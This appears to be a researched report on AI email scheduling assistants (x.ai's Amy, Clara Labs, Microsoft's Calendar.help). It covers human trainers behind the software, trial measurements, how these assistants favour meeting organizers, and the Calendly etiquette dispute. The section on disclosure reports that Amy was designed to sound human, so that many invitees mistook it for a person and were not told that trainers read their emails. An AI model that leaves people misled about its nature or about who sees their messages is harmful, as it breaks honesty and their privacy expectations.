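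These accounts can be reconciled. In the design on the slides, a change in the meeting's state triggers the next action. If a trainer marks an email as accepting Tuesday at four, the software can write and send the invitation without further help, but the trainer has made the important decision. Wang could therefore truthfully say that nobody chose Amy's words, and the trainer could reasonably feel that he was supervising what Amy did.

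x.ai's staff of human trainers grew even as the company worked toward doing without them. Business Insider counted 39 trainers among 93 employees in late 2016. Notes to a later podcast by Leveling Up, recorded after x.ai's funding had risen from about $35 million to $44 million, list 101 data labellers and 53 engineers. x.ai was also handling more meetings, and every label could help improve the software, so the growth does not necessarily mean that the software was failing. But the company evidently could not yet run the service without trainers, although it had told GeekWire in 2015 that its prices would not have to cover human labor. The monthly price was also higher than the $9 to $15 Mortensen had suggested to CNNMoney in September 2015. A little over a year later, the professional edition cost $39.

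*Speed versus specificity* (Laska, 2018), presented at an industry conference, describes how Clara Labs divided the work into two kinds of task. In an annotation task, a worker labelled a piece of text without needing to know the meeting's history. The software combined these labels with its existing information about the meeting and prepared the next step. In a review task, a worker who could see the history sometimes checked the result. When an email was too complex for Clara, the software passed it to employees working from home around the world, according to UC Today.

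Clara's workers had to annotate messages quickly, because an invitee could be waiting for the answer, but also precisely enough to train the software. Laska's talk was about the conflict between these aims. If Ben writes that he can do any Tuesday after two except the 14th, a worker in a hurry might enter just the next few times he is free. That would be enough to arrange this meeting, but the software would learn more if the worker marked "any Tuesday" as a repeating rule, "after two" as a limit on it and "the 14th" as an exception that refers back to the Tuesdays. This takes longer, and Clara's workers were not specialists in language. Laska concluded that one screen or set of labels might not be able to serve both purposes equally well.

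### What the companies measured

x.ai's best-known figure concerned speed. Mortensen told Quartz's *‘You’re a real sweetheart’* that people needed an average of 2.2 days to set up a meeting and that x.ai's assistants had cut this to 1.8 days, with most of the remaining delay due to the humans. The saving is a little under ten hours. This is the company's own figure, from its trial period, and the article does not describe the meetings that x.ai compared. If subscribers gave Amy their simpler meetings and arranged the awkward ones themselves, Amy would have looked faster without being any better at the job.

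The other speed figure was a median response time of nine minutes. Mortensen gave it to Business Insider in late 2016 in answer to an earlier complaint from a user in London, who had noticed that Amy's emails often arrived only in the afternoon, when the trainers in New York were starting work. Mortensen said that the system now ran around the clock, and that its speed made it "obvious" that x.ai was handling more emails automatically and without any checking. But a quick answer at midnight could also have come from software with a person on the night shift. The trainer interviewed by HireArt worked from three in the afternoon until eleven at night, and another team took over until seven.

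The 2015 slides report accuracy only for time expressions. On x.ai's own collection of emails, the software had a recall of 85 percent and a precision of 97 percent, so it missed about 15 of every 100 expressions it should have caught, and about 3 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. For a scheduler, missing a time is the less harmful error, because a person can fill it in, whereas a wrong time may go straight into somebody's calendar. The software must also get a meeting's people, place, length and intent right, which these figures don't measure, and it can make a mistake with each of them at several points in an email exchange.

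Neither x.ai nor Clara Labs published the share of meetings that its assistant arranged wrongly, or how often a worker had to intervene. Microsoft did publish how often workers intervened for Calendar.help. Reviewers mostly reported good results. Amy booked every meeting that GeekWire's reviewer tried, and CBS's reviewer counted one failure. But these were a few people trying out a product, and they judged it mainly as subscribers.

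Nobody published a measure of invitee satisfaction either. The closest is Mortensen's statement to Quartz that for 11 percent of the events arranged during the trial, someone sent Amy at least one email purely to thank or praise it. He took this as a compliment to the design. The figure is weak evidence of how invitees felt because it does not separate them from subscribers. People also thank assistants out of habit, and some thought Amy was a person.

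### Whether invitees knew

Amy's emails disclosed that it was an AI. Quartz reproduces the signature, which gave Amy's name and the title of personal assistant, followed by a line describing "an artificially intelligent assistant that schedules meetings". According to GeekWire, x.ai added that line so that guests would know. The full name, Amy Ingram, also contained hints. Its initials spell AI, and specialists could recognize the surname as a play on "n-gram", a term for a short run of words in the computer analysis of language.

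Many people did not realize that Amy was an AI. Business Insider's reporter read the signature properly only after 13 emails. The MediaPost columnist suspected nothing during her first exchange and learned the truth weeks later from another of Amy's subscribers. ASI's *Who Is Amy Ingram?* (2018) describes how its writer corresponded with Amy for several days that year and looked up the name only because Amy seemed to have made a mistake. Mortensen told Quartz that other people turned up at x.ai's office asking for Amy. Mic's *Amy the Virtual Assistant Is So Human-Like* reports that somebody asked Amy on a date nearly every month in 2015. x.ai had a polite reply ready, explaining that Amy was an artificial intelligence and could not come.

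Mortensen said publicly that he did not want to mislead anyone. In 2018 he told Verdict AI's *What's your relationship with conversational AI* that he would rather say upfront that Amy was a machine, and have people thank it anyway because it did the job well. Yet x.ai also employed designers to make Amy's emails sound human, and in his own account of the company he boasted that people routinely mistook Amy for a person. A line at the foot of an email is easy to overlook, particularly when the rest reads like a message from a secretary. The names could add to the confusion, since Clara's customers could rename the assistant and give it a surname, and x.ai planned to let paying clients choose a new name for Amy.

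Subscribers had to decide for themselves whether to tell their contacts that the assistant was a bot. RedMonk's reviewer found that most people never realized it, and his only real problem with Amy was whether he had to tell them, or should. GeekWire's reviewer told some of his contacts and not others, to see what would happen. In TrustRadius' *Overall Satisfaction with x.ai*, a subscriber wrote in 2021 that he now called his assistant "X.ai scheduler" because the names Amy and Andrew had confused some people.

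People wrote differently once they knew Amy was software. By her third encounter with Amy, the MediaPost columnist had stopped using pleasantries, which she found "freeing". But Mortensen told Verdict AI that subscribers could see the whole exchange, and that some thought less of a contact who had been rude to Amy, even though they would not have cared how that person treated any other program.

The signature also did not mention the trainers. An invitee who read it carefully would have learned that Amy was software, but not that a stranger in New York might be reading the reply. The former trainer told HireArt that people sent Amy things they clearly did not expect any human to see. Subscribers had chosen the service and could have looked into how it worked, but Ben had only answered an email about a meeting.

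## What Microsoft's Calendar.help trials measured, 2015 to 2016

The 2017 paper by Cranshaw and colleagues on Calendar.help, Microsoft's email assistant, is still the most complete published measurement of such a service. It reports how many requests users made, how long workers spent on them, and why the routine procedure failed.

Calendar.help came out of FUSE Labs, a Microsoft Research group. Pamela Bhattacharya, who joined the team in October 2016, said on the Microsoft Research Podcast (2020) that the project began as a gig-work platform for executive assistants. The team soon noticed, she said, how much trouble scheduling caused. Microsoft later renamed the assistant Scheduler.

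### Software, routine workers and experts

As a subscriber, Ana could copy an assistant called Cal into an email, much as she would have copied in Amy. The system split her request into small questions, such as whether the email was about a new meeting or an existing one, how long the meeting should last, and who was coming. Cranshaw and colleagues call each question a microtask, with a fixed input, such as one email, and a fixed kind of answer, such as a length of time or a phone number.

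Software tried to answer each question first. If the software had low confidence in its answer, or if nobody had written a program for that question, the question went to a routine worker. The worker's screen showed instructions, the email and the possible answers, with as little else as possible. If none of the answers fitted, the worker clicked a button labelled "I can't answer", and an expert took over the request. The expert could read all of Cal's correspondence about the meeting and see an anonymized version of Ana's calendar. The expert then decided whether to write to somebody, send the invitation, cancel the meeting or wait.

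*Escalation* means passing a request from software to a worker, or from a routine worker to an expert. The system also escalated a request automatically when the conversation departed from the script, for example if Ben wrote twice or not at all.

Because an expert was always available, Cal could handle unusual requests from the first day. The team could also watch what the experts did and turn common cases into routine ones. For example, some users wanted an invitee's phone number in the invitation so that they could make the call. At first, an expert had to write to the invitee and ask for it. After seeing enough of these requests, the team added a standard step for requesting the number.

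The tiers were less distinct in the trials than this description suggests. The same workers handled both the routine questions and the expert tasks, so "expert" describes the kind of task more than the person doing it. The team also put little language-processing software into live use, because users expected more accuracy than it could deliver. As a result, even requests that never reached the expert tier took up a worker's time. One user learned from Cal that her email signature contained a typo, which scheduling software would be unlikely to point out.

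### How a ballot email worked

Cal sent ballot emails much as Amy did. Ben might get a list of times when Ana was free, such as Tuesday at nine, Tuesday at two and Thursday at ten. If he picked one, Cal put the meeting on Ana's calendar and sent him an invitation file that he could open in his own calendar program.

Matching an invitee's reply to the times offered was hard because replies can be ambiguous. Bhattacharya gave the Microsoft Research Podcast the example of an invitee who is offered two times on Tuesday and one on Thursday and answers that Tuesday works. The invitee may mean either of the Tuesday times or may have noticed only one of them. People also rule out times indirectly, as in "next week, but I'm out of the office on Thursday," which leaves the same days open as "next week except Thursday."

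Like Amy, Cal kept negotiating if none of the times suited Ben and reminded him if he did not answer. If he still did not answer, an expert took over. With several invitees, Cal wrote to each person separately to spare everyone emails that did not concern them. Chloe therefore could not see Ben's reply and adapt to it.

### Four rounds of testing

Cranshaw and colleagues tested the service in two short studies with paid participants and a long field trial in two parts.

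| | Dates | Users | Invitees | Meetings | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people only | April 2015 | 11 | 100 | 146 | 2,638 |
| Study 2: first version of the system | June to September 2015 | 24 | 61 | 124 | 1,723 |
| Study 3a: field trial | November 2015 to March 2016 | 65 | 1,030 | 918 | 8,884 |
| Study 3b: field trial, second release | April to August 2016 | 178 | 1,981 | 1,626 | 15,659 |

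The first study was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which people do the work of software that does not exist yet. Six freelance assistants, working in shifts from a shared inbox, arranged every meeting by hand. The 11 users included a wedding florist, a hospital administrator and an emergency-management official. Each user was paid $100 and had to schedule at least five meetings a week for two weeks. The second study had the same payment and quota, but the workers used an early version of the three-tier system.

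The first study paid participants to schedule five meetings a week, so they had a reason to use the service whether or not they liked it. Some booked "meetings" with no invitees, possibly to reach their quota. For the field trial, the team dropped the payment and the quota and offered Calendar.help to employees of a multinational technology company with about 100,000 staff. Employees applied to join, and the team favored recruiters and people in sales, marketing and business development because they often met people from outside the company.

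This was a sensible way to find meetings that shared calendars could not handle, but it limits how far the results apply to scheduling elsewhere. The users were volunteers at one firm, and many were recruiters. Job candidates have good reason to accept any time a recruiter offers if they want the job, and may never answer if they don't. Users also chose which meetings to hand over, and typically did not use Cal to schedule meetings with people senior to them.

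### The 1,894 requests

Most of the published figures come from the second part of the field trial, because by then the team had fixed several bugs and added thorough logging. The 178 users made 1,894 requests, and 1,626 of these ended with a meeting on the calendar. Cranshaw and colleagues give the success rate as 82 percent, but 1,626 is about 86 percent of 1,894, and their count of 268 unsuccessful requests also fits the higher figure.

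According to the paper, organizers cancelled the other 268 requests before Cal had finished, typically because they were only testing the service or because a recruiter had approached somebody who might not want a new job. The paper also reports that 14 percent of all requests never got a reply. That would be about 265 requests, so many of the cancelled requests may have been ones an invitee had ignored.

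The 86 percent figure may understate how well Cal did, since it is hard to blame a scheduler for a candidate's lack of interest. But the figure is also generous, because it counts every meeting that reached the calendar, and the paper does not report how many were at the wrong time or how many the participants later had to move.

A few people also accounted for most of the use. Of the 178 users, 83 made only one request and 35 made ten or more. The ten heaviest users scheduled 1,016 meetings, well over half the total, and one of them scheduled 180 in about 13 weeks. Cranshaw and colleagues took the steady use as a sign that people found Cal useful. That is reasonable for those who kept using it, but nearly half of the users made no second request during the trial, although some of them may have joined near the end.

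### The work behind each request

Routine workers and software completed 39 percent of the requests on their own, and the other 61 percent needed an expert. Requests that never reached an expert took an average of 2.6 minutes of work, while those that did took 19.3 minutes, almost 16 of which went to expert tasks. That works out to roughly 13 minutes per request overall.

One user estimated that Cal saved him three to five minutes per meeting. If that was typical, the workers spent more time on a meeting than the organizer saved. The same user thought Cal might save him two or three hours a week, but even at five minutes a meeting, he would need 24 meetings a week to save two hours, and the heaviest user in the trial averaged 13. These estimates came from an interview, and nobody timed the users. Some users also valued Cal for keeping track of who had not answered and following up with them,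 a benefit that is harder to measure in minutes.

Cranshaw and colleagues read the gap between 2.6 and 19.3 minutes as support for splitting the work into small questions. It may be, but the easy requests stayed in the lower tiers and the difficult ones reached the experts, so the comparison is not fair. An expert would presumably have needed much less than 19 minutes for a meeting that Ben accepted in his first reply. Requests that ended up with an expert had also taken longer in the lower tiers, at 3.4 minutes, which suggests they were harder. To measure the benefit of the small questions, the team would have had to assign similar requests at random to one method or the other.

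### Why the routine broke down

The most common reason for involving an expert, at 32 percent of cases, was that an invitee sent several replies or one that did not fit the expected sequence. In 27 percent of cases none of the proposed times suited everyone, and in 26 percent the system timed out waiting for a reply. A request could have more than one of these problems, so the percentages overlap.

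Routine workers gave up on a question much less often. Trouble interpreting a ballot reply accounted for 8 percent, trouble proposing times for 7 percent, and trouble working out who should attend for 2 percent. In another 7 percent, the system could not open the organizer's calendar. The remaining 14 percent had other or unrecorded causes.

All three leading reasons concern what invitees did, and better language software would have helped mainly with the first. It could not have made Ben reply or made him free on Tuesday. If the percentages refer to all the requests that reached an expert, then in about one in six of them, no offered time suited everyone. Fewer than one in six requests involved three or more people, so at least some of these conflicts were between just two.

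The team estimated that the automatic reminder to people who had not replied brought in 15 to 22 percent more ballot replies, and expected a second reminder to add another 5 to 7 percent. After the trial, it built the second reminder, followed by a warning to the organizer and then an automatic cancellation unless the organizer wanted to keep trying.

The reminders also drew a complaint from a job candidate, who told a recruiter that Cal was too pushy. The recruiter had to smooth things over, joking that she had passed the feedback on to Cal's manager. The team had Cal send follow-ups only during business hours, but acknowledged that the timing might need more work.

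### How well software could read the emails

Workers had labelled thousands of emails during the trial, and the team used their answers to test whether software might take over from them. It ran these tests offline, on stored emails that had already been handled.

In the first test, a program used an invitee's reply to guess whether they had accepted each time on the ballot. It looked for words from a hand-made list, including weekday names, "first", "second", "and", "or", "all" and "none". It then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to make each guess from the words it found. The team trained the program on 80 percent of the sample and tested it on the rest.

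The program got 87.8 percent of the individual times right but only 73.2 percent of whole ballots, because one mistake makes the whole ballot wrong. If its mistakes were independent, it would get about 68 percent of three-time ballots entirely right. Always guessing the most common answer scored 63.8 percent on individual times and 10.9 percent on whole ballots.

The program was therefore far better than a trivial guess but not good enough to book meetings unsupervised. Cranshaw and colleagues imagined a better version that would act on a reply when its confidence was high and leave the other replies to a worker.

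In the second, harder test, the team used SUTime, a tool from Stanford University, to find time expressions in 994 opening requests. Simple rules then chose which expression referred to the meeting. In a long thread, the program used only the latest email, and if that contained several times, it took the one closest to Cal's name. This gave the correct length for 62 percent of the meetings and the correct time for 39 percent.

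Much of the difficulty was in choosing the relevant times. Users copied Cal into conversations already under way, and a thread about a project can mention several dates unrelated to the next meeting. The team showed workers all the times the tool had found and let them mark the right ones, which sped up the work and produced examples for training a better program.

Language models have since outperformed tools of this kind, although the closest comparison uses news articles. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on expressions of time that somebody had already located in the text. Both models converted them into dates more accurately than a conventional program, which was right at least 94 percent of the time. The models seemed better at using context, for instance when an article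 mentioned a day without its month, as Ben does when he writes "the 14th" to an email assistant.

Models do less well if they must also find the time expressions. In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) had six language models pick out every time expression in news text and translate each into code that calculates the exact period. The models averaged 62 percent on the text the researchers used to choose a model. On new text, the two models the researchers tested with the same instructions got about half right. These scores are not directly comparable with Calendar.help's 39 percent, because a scheduler can ignore most of the dates in a thread as long as it picks the right one.

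### Mostly meetings of two

In the main trial, 84 percent of requests were for two-person meetings and 15 percent, or about 280, were for meetings of three to 11 people. Cranshaw and colleagues do not report success rates, work times or reasons for escalation separately for these larger meetings. Cal could have failed at half of them and still reached an overall success rate of 86 percent, so that rate is little evidence of how well it scheduled groups.

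The paper reports that Cal sometimes had difficulty settling on a time for complex meetings, particularly large ones, without sharing calendar information among all the invitees. A hypothetical example shows why. If Cal offers three times and each invitee independently has an even chance of being free for each one, the chance that at least one time works for everyone is 88 percent with one invitee, 58 percent with two, 18 percent with four, and about 0.3 percent with ten. Cal could offer more times, but invitees would have to check a longer list and their replies would be harder to interpret.

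Cranshaw and colleagues thought a shared poll might work better for such meetings, because people sometimes change their constraints when they see what suits others. If Ben sees that four colleagues have chosen Tuesday at two, he may decide to move his appointment at that hour. In a private exchange with Cal, he would just have said he was busy.

*Togedule* (Song, Ashktorab and Malone, 2025) describes a scheduling tool that drops unpromising times as answers come in. In an early trial with ten people, those who saw only a few promising times were more likely to mark times that might work, in addition to times that definitely did. The trial was very small, but it also suggests that how busy people say they are depends partly on how they are asked.

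### The invitees' side

The main trial involved 11 times as many invitees as users, but the team's interviews and quotations come almost entirely from users. One user said that many invitees took Cal for a real person. Cranshaw and colleagues acknowledged that invitees still had to check the offered times against their own calendars by hand, so some of the time saved for the organizer came with work for the invitees. Bhattacharya told the Microsoft Research Podcast that invitees often did not know how to react when the assistant wrote to them, or whether they could answer by email.

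The trial also did not measure which times invitees preferred. When an invitee accepted a time on a ballot, the team learned only that the time was possible, not how it compared with the times Cal had left out. In the earlier example, Ben gives Monday morning a 2 out of 10 and Wednesday morning a 9. If Cal had offered him only Monday and he had accepted, the trial would have recorded a success.

Song and colleagues studied the two groups separately, in one experiment with 48 attendees and another with 18 organizers. They compared their tool with written messages and a shared calendar. Attendees reported less mental effort with the tool than with either alternative, and organizers made faster and better decisions.

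## Why the organizer's preferences usually prevailed

Email assistants booked only times that everyone accepted, but they searched for those times in a way that favored the organizer. The size of that advantage is uncertain. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the organizer and the invitees to rate every possible time in advance, then compare the ratings with the time the assistant booked. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the claim that organizers usually prevailed is inferred from how the assistants worked and what their users reported.

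*Rhythm of Work* (2023), a study of information workers' scheduling preferences and habits, comes closest to showing that organizers' preferences prevail. Respondents' preferences matched their practices only to a limited extent, and many thought that meetings would be better scheduled if organizers could see more of attendees' preferences. The study concludes that optimizing for the organizer's preferences "may not be sufficient". This is some evidence that attendees' preferences are overlooked, but it doesn't show that organizers' preferences prevail, since organizers may also meet at times they dislike.

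### How the procedure favored the organizer

The organizer's advantage began with calendar access. The assistant could read Ana's calendar but not Ben's, so it worked around all of her commitments, including any desk work she had blocked out, before it wrote to him.

The scheduler then offered Ben a few of Ana's free slots. He could accept one in a few words. To get a different time, he would have to suggest one without seeing her calendar, and it might take several attempts to find a time when she was free.

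Ana could also state a preference once and have the assistant apply it to every meeting, while Ben had to repeat his in each exchange, and the assistant might not use it even then. According to Cranshaw and colleagues, Calendar.help's workers recorded which of the offered times an invitee had selected, so "Monday at nine is perfect" and "I suppose I could do Monday at nine" would both count as a yes.

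Cal also stopped searching early. Once the invitees had replied with their choice, it put the meeting on the calendar without checking whether another time would have suited everybody better. This was reasonable because each further question would have meant another email and perhaps another day's wait, but it also meant that the times offered first had the best chance of being booked.

Payment gave the companies a reason to design their assistants to favor the organizer. Unlike Ben, Ana paid for x.ai and could cancel her subscription if she disliked the results. The company also had some reason to please Ben, since he might become a customer, as the MediaPost columnist did after corresponding with Amy. But payment can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft paid the users in its early studies, and Cranshaw and colleagues mention no subscription fee in the field trial, yet Cal still drew up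 its ballots from the subscriber's calendar.

Finally, Ben had to check the offered times against his own calendar by hand, so he did the work while the organizer benefited, a split that Grudin had criticized in 1988. Checking by hand probably also helped the organizer's preferences prevail, because Ben could accept the first time on the list if he was free then and stop reading.

### The effect of who proposes

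In the example with six half-days, Ana's first three free times are Monday morning, Tuesday morning and Tuesday afternoon, which are also the three she likes best. A ballot limited to these times leaves out Wednesday morning, which has the highest total.

Suppose Ben and Chloe say only whether they are free at each time. Ben is free Monday morning and Tuesday afternoon, and Chloe is free at all three times. That leaves two possible times, and if the assistant breaks the tie in Ana's favor, it books Monday morning.

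| How the assistant chooses | Time booked | Ana's score | Ben's and Chloe's scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total of all possible times | Wed am | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Highest total of the times on the ballot | Tue pm | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Yes-or-no answers, with ties going to Ana | Mon am | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Leaving Wednesday off the ballot loses the group two points, and treating the replies as showing only availability loses it another five. The assistant could easily have avoided the larger loss by asking Ben and Chloe which of the two remaining times they preferred, since both would have said Tuesday afternoon.

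Ana's advantage is smaller if she is meeting only Ben. He would probably choose the time he likes best on the ballot, Tuesday afternoon, which scores 7 for him and 5 for her, so Ana doesn't get her favorite. Wednesday morning would have scored 9 for him and 3 for her. Both times total 12, so the ballot only shifts two points from Ben to Ana. Most Calendar.help requests were for meetings of two, so this smaller advantage may have been more common.

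The advantage goes to whoever makes the offer. If Ben were the organizer, the assistant would follow the same rules and offer his three best times: Wednesday morning, Monday afternoon and Tuesday afternoon. Ana is busy on Monday afternoon, and Ben would break the tie between the other two times by choosing Wednesday. If Chloe were the organizer, the meeting would also be on Wednesday morning, the only one of her three best times when Ana and Ben are both free. In both cases the group would get its highest total, but only because Ben's and Chloe's favorite among the possible times happens to be the best for the group as a whole.

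If the three of them took turns calling meetings, some of these advantages would cancel out over time. They would not if Ana called most of the meetings, as a manager or a recruiter might. (In later experiments, language-model agents also tended to concede to whoever had requested the meeting.)

### Booking links, polls and shared calendars

Other ways of arranging a meeting divide the decisions differently.

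| | Who decides which times are on offer | What invitees can tell the organizer | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot email | The assistant, from the organizer's free slots | Which times they accept, or that they want another | A single invitee; with several, the assistant or the organizer |
| Booking link | The organizer | Which slot they have picked | The invitee |
| Group poll | The organizer | Yes or no to each time, and sometimes "if need be" | The organizer |
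| Shared calendars | Everyone, by marking time as busy | That they are free or busy, and later whether they accept | The organizer, unless an invitee declines |

A *booking link* opens a web page where an invitee picks one of the free slots the organizer has published. Calendly, which Tope Awotona founded in 2013, is one of the best-known services. If Ana published all her free half-days, Ben would pick Wednesday morning, his favorite, and she would get only a 3. A link with many slots therefore gives a single invitee more influence than a ballot with three slots.

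Ana can take that influence back by publishing fewer slots, or extend it by publishing hours she would normally keep free of meetings. In McElroy (2022), *How ‘book a time on my calendar’ became one of the most aggressive things...*, the consultant Gustavo Razzetti describes a separate link that he sends only to clients in Europe. It shows him as available from 6:30 to 8:00 a.m. US Central time, when he would not meet anyone else. A basic link works less well for a larger group because the first invitee to click chooses the time for the others.

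In a group poll on a site such as Doodle, the organizer lists some times, the participants mark the ones they can manage, and the organizer chooses. If everyone marked every time they could manage, Monday morning, Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning would each get three votes. Ana would again have a tie to settle, and she could pick Monday. But Ben and Chloe could prevent this by leaving Monday morning unmarked, even though they are free then.

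People do seem to hold back times in this way. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) analyzed more than 340,000 polls that people in the United States created over three months in 2011. Most were open polls, where participants can see earlier answers, rather than hidden polls, where they can't. On average, participants marked 53 percent of the times as possible in open polls but only 39 percent in hidden ones. Hiding answers presumably doesn't change how busy people are, so some of the refusals in hidden polls were probably preferences rather than hard constraints. However, organizers chose the kind of poll, and only about 2 percent of the polls were hidden, so the two kinds may have been for different sorts of events.

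Answers in open polls also agreed more closely with earlier answers. To see which times received the extra approvals, Zou and colleagues looked at the eleventh person to answer in larger polls. In open polls, this person was more likely to approve times that nearly everyone or hardly anyone had already approved. For times of middling popularity, the kind of poll made no clear difference.

Approving a popular time helps the group agree, but it is harder to explain why unpopular times also get more approvals in open polls. Zou and colleagues propose that participants want to look flexible, and that an inconvenient time is safe to approve if it is unlikely to win. Laziness would have the opposite effect, because people who didn't bother to check times with little chance of winning would approve fewer of them. A simulation based on the flexibility idea reproduced the pattern by having participants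 approve all their favorite times, along with inconvenient but possible times that were either very popular or very unpopular.

Under this rule, if Ben answers last and sees that Ana and Chloe have both marked Monday morning, he marks it too, although he would give it a 2. The organizer probably often answers first, so her answers could influence the others in the same way. But Zou and colleagues found that in open polls the first person to answer approved times at a rate 20 percent above the average, and an organizer who marks almost everything gives the others little to follow. Her main advantages are still that she wrote the list and makes the final choice.

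In *Doodle Around the World*, Reinecke, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) examined 1.5 million polls from 211 countries and also found more agreement when participants could see each other's answers. On average, 20 percent of the times in open polls suited everybody, compared with 11 percent in hidden polls. The share in open polls was 28 percent in India and 15 percent in the United States. More generally, participants in countries that social scientists class as collectivist marked fewer times as possible but agreed on more of them, which suggests that they concentrated on times that others had already accepted. The relationship was modest, and the researchers didn't know what the polls were for, so differences in how people used Doodle might explain part of it.

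Participants also answered open polls faster, after about 36 hours rather than 45. Reinecke and colleagues thought people might know that early answers carry more weight. But a participant who answers early may feel obliged to hold every time she marked as free until the organizer decides.

A poll therefore lets invitees influence each other, which they could not do when Cal wrote to each of them separately. Researchers do not yet know whether polls reduce the organizer's advantage. Reinecke and colleagues did not know participants' rank, and neither study reports which times the organizers finally chose.

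With shared calendars, nobody has to send a list of possible times or reply to one. Ana can see when Ben and Chloe are free and schedule a meeting then, and they can decline it afterwards. But she can't see whether they would mind meeting at that time. Reinecke and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers to meet in the afternoon unless the meeting is with her boss or a colleague in another time zone. People protect their time by marking it as busy, the only signal the calendar provides. McElroy describes workers who enter "fake" meetings to keep time for their work.

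### The Calendly dispute of 2022

On January 26, 2022, the investor Sam Lessin, a former vice president at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that people who send a Calendly link are telling the recipient that "you are less important than them". He called sending one a "Get in line" move. He thought two people arranging a meeting should discuss their priorities and both be ready to move things. According to Westpac's *Are you guilty of calendar power play* (2022), he also said he would never click on such a link.

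The argument continued for days. Many people replied that links save everybody a long exchange of emails, and Nieman Lab quotes a user who insisted that nobody was thinking about power. One venture capitalist joked that anyone who disregarded his Calendly links would be banned from raising money in Silicon Valley. The joke relied on Lessin's point, since a founder who needs money can't easily ignore an investor's link.

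It is hard to know how many people shared Lessin's view. Thompson (2021), in *Making scheduling human*, Calendly's guide to etiquette, cites an informal poll in which 32 percent of respondents called such tools impersonal or a bit rude. Lentz (2022), in *Public opinion on scheduling etiquette is shifting*, also for Calendly, argues that opinion was becoming more favorable. She compares an informal poll from April 2020, which split evenly, with an analysis after the dispute that found 85 percent of sentiment on Twitter neutral or positive. The comparison is weak because Calendly had an interest in the result, the people who answer such polls or post about a quarrel aren't a representative sample, and neutral posts don't express approval.

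The ballot email offers Ben fewer meeting times than a link does, so a complaint about control would apply better to the email. Yet Amy's emails received many thanks. One likely reason is that Amy wrote to Ben, answered his questions and sent the invitation, so he seemed to be dealing with Ana's secretary. A link sent without comment leaves him to do the booking. Cait Lamberton, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, told McElroy that people feel respected when they are heard and have some control, and that an automatic reply consisting only of a link can feel very disrespectful.

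Calendly's marketing chief, Patrick Moran, thought the sender could solve the problem by adding about twenty words to say that the recipient was welcome to suggest times or send their own link. Lentz recommends similar wording and compares it to wrapping a gift, but it can change more than the presentation, because if Ben suggests his own times, he gains the proposer's advantage.

### Rank and refusal

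Whether a scheduling link gives offense also depends on who needs the meeting. Wes Kao's newsletter post *Unspoken power dynamics of Calendly* points out that patients expect a doctor's office to have an automated booking system, whereas someone pitching to an investor might reasonably hesitate to ask the investor to work around her schedule. *Calendar wars*, a post on the blog Beast of Traal, adds that refusing every link is a privilege, since people who often need things from others simply click.

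Calendar.help's users were aware of rank too. Some enjoyed appearing to have a personal assistant, which their colleagues associated with executives. One man, whose job was to build a network of peers at other companies, worried that having an assistant would seem to place him above them, so he sometimes called Cal his colleague. Users typically avoided using Cal to schedule meetings with people senior to them.

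This limits what we can conclude from the trial about organizers' advantage. If users arranged meetings with their superiors by hand, the trial included few of the cases in which the invitee was most likely to dictate the time. The procedure may have favored organizers in the meetings they delegated, while they still gave way to their superiors when scheduling by hand.

*MEETING BOT* (2018) describes a scheduler that applied rank in the opposite direction. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, on simulated people who found some times uncomfortable. They assumed that participants usually agree when a senior person asks for a meeting, and programmed the simulation to match. The scheduler learned to request the uncomfortable times whenever the organizer was senior. Because the designers built in this deference, the result is not evidence of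 how real employees behave. It illustrates a risk of judging a scheduler by whether people accept its proposals, since a junior employee may accept because of the organizer's rank, not because the time is convenient.

Ordinary invitees had some power too. They could ask for another day, as the MediaPost columnist successfully did, or decline, or not answer, which happened to about one in seven Calendar.help requests. An invitee whom the organizer badly needs can name a time. Ana would probably move her desk work to meet an investor, even if her calendar marked that time as busy. Lessin's refusal to click on links likewise leaves the sender to arrange the meeting some other way or give it up. The evidence that powerful invitees impose their own times consists of such anecdotes and arguments, not counts of how often they do it.

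Everyone else can refuse a proposed time, but this protects their hard constraints better than their preferences. Ben will turn down a time when he has to be in court, but he is less likely to turn down Monday morning just because he would rate it a 2, especially if he doesn't know that Wednesday was possible.

### The case for a loyal assistant

One defense of the organizer's advantage is that an assistant owes loyalty to the person who engaged it. Ana's human secretary would also start from Ana's calendar and protect her mornings, and few people would call that unfair to Ben, who can look after his own interests or engage an assistant to do so. If scheduling is a negotiation, as Akilian of Clara Labs told Bruner, a negotiator normally represents one side. An assistant that gave everyone equal weight would also be using Ana's time for people who had never asked it to represent them.

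The defense is stronger if invitees know whose assistant is writing to them, and the email assistants were fairly open about this. Ben might not realize that Cal was partly software, but he had little reason to mistake it for a neutral party, because Ana had copied Cal into the conversation and Calendar.help's users usually introduced it as their assistant.

An assistant can still be loyal to Ana while considering Ben's preferences. Ana may care about his convenience because he is a customer or a friend, or because she wants him to be alert in the meeting. One respondent in *Rhythm of Work* reported spending "a lot of time being considerate". An assistant that records only whether Ben can attend can't help Ana be considerate, and it may book her favorite time when she would gladly have given it up. It would serve her better by asking him which times he likes best, even if she still made the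 final decision.

The scheduling tool that Song and colleagues built leaves the decision with the organizer but gives her more information to base it on. She marks each attendee as essential, optional or not coming, and the attendees have no say in who counts as essential. The tool then recommends several meeting times, which it calculates in two ways, one of which gives more weight to attendees who say they might be able to come. The designers saw no general answer to whether one important person's attendance matters more than that of three optional people, so they show the organizer alternatives to choose from.

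Loyalty to the user is also no reason to favor one person over another when both use the same assistant. When x.ai's assistants, Amy and Andrew, arranged a meeting between two subscribers, the company owed both the same service, so a rule favoring whoever asked first would have needed some other justification.

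## Where email assistants failed with human assistants and with each other

In the opening example, Ben might have a secretary who answers his mail, and Chloe might use a scheduler from a rival company. Ana's email assistant would then have to arrange the meeting with the secretary and the other scheduler. The evidence on such exchanges consists of anecdotes and company statements, so it can show what kinds of mistakes happened but not how often.

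### What a secretary knows

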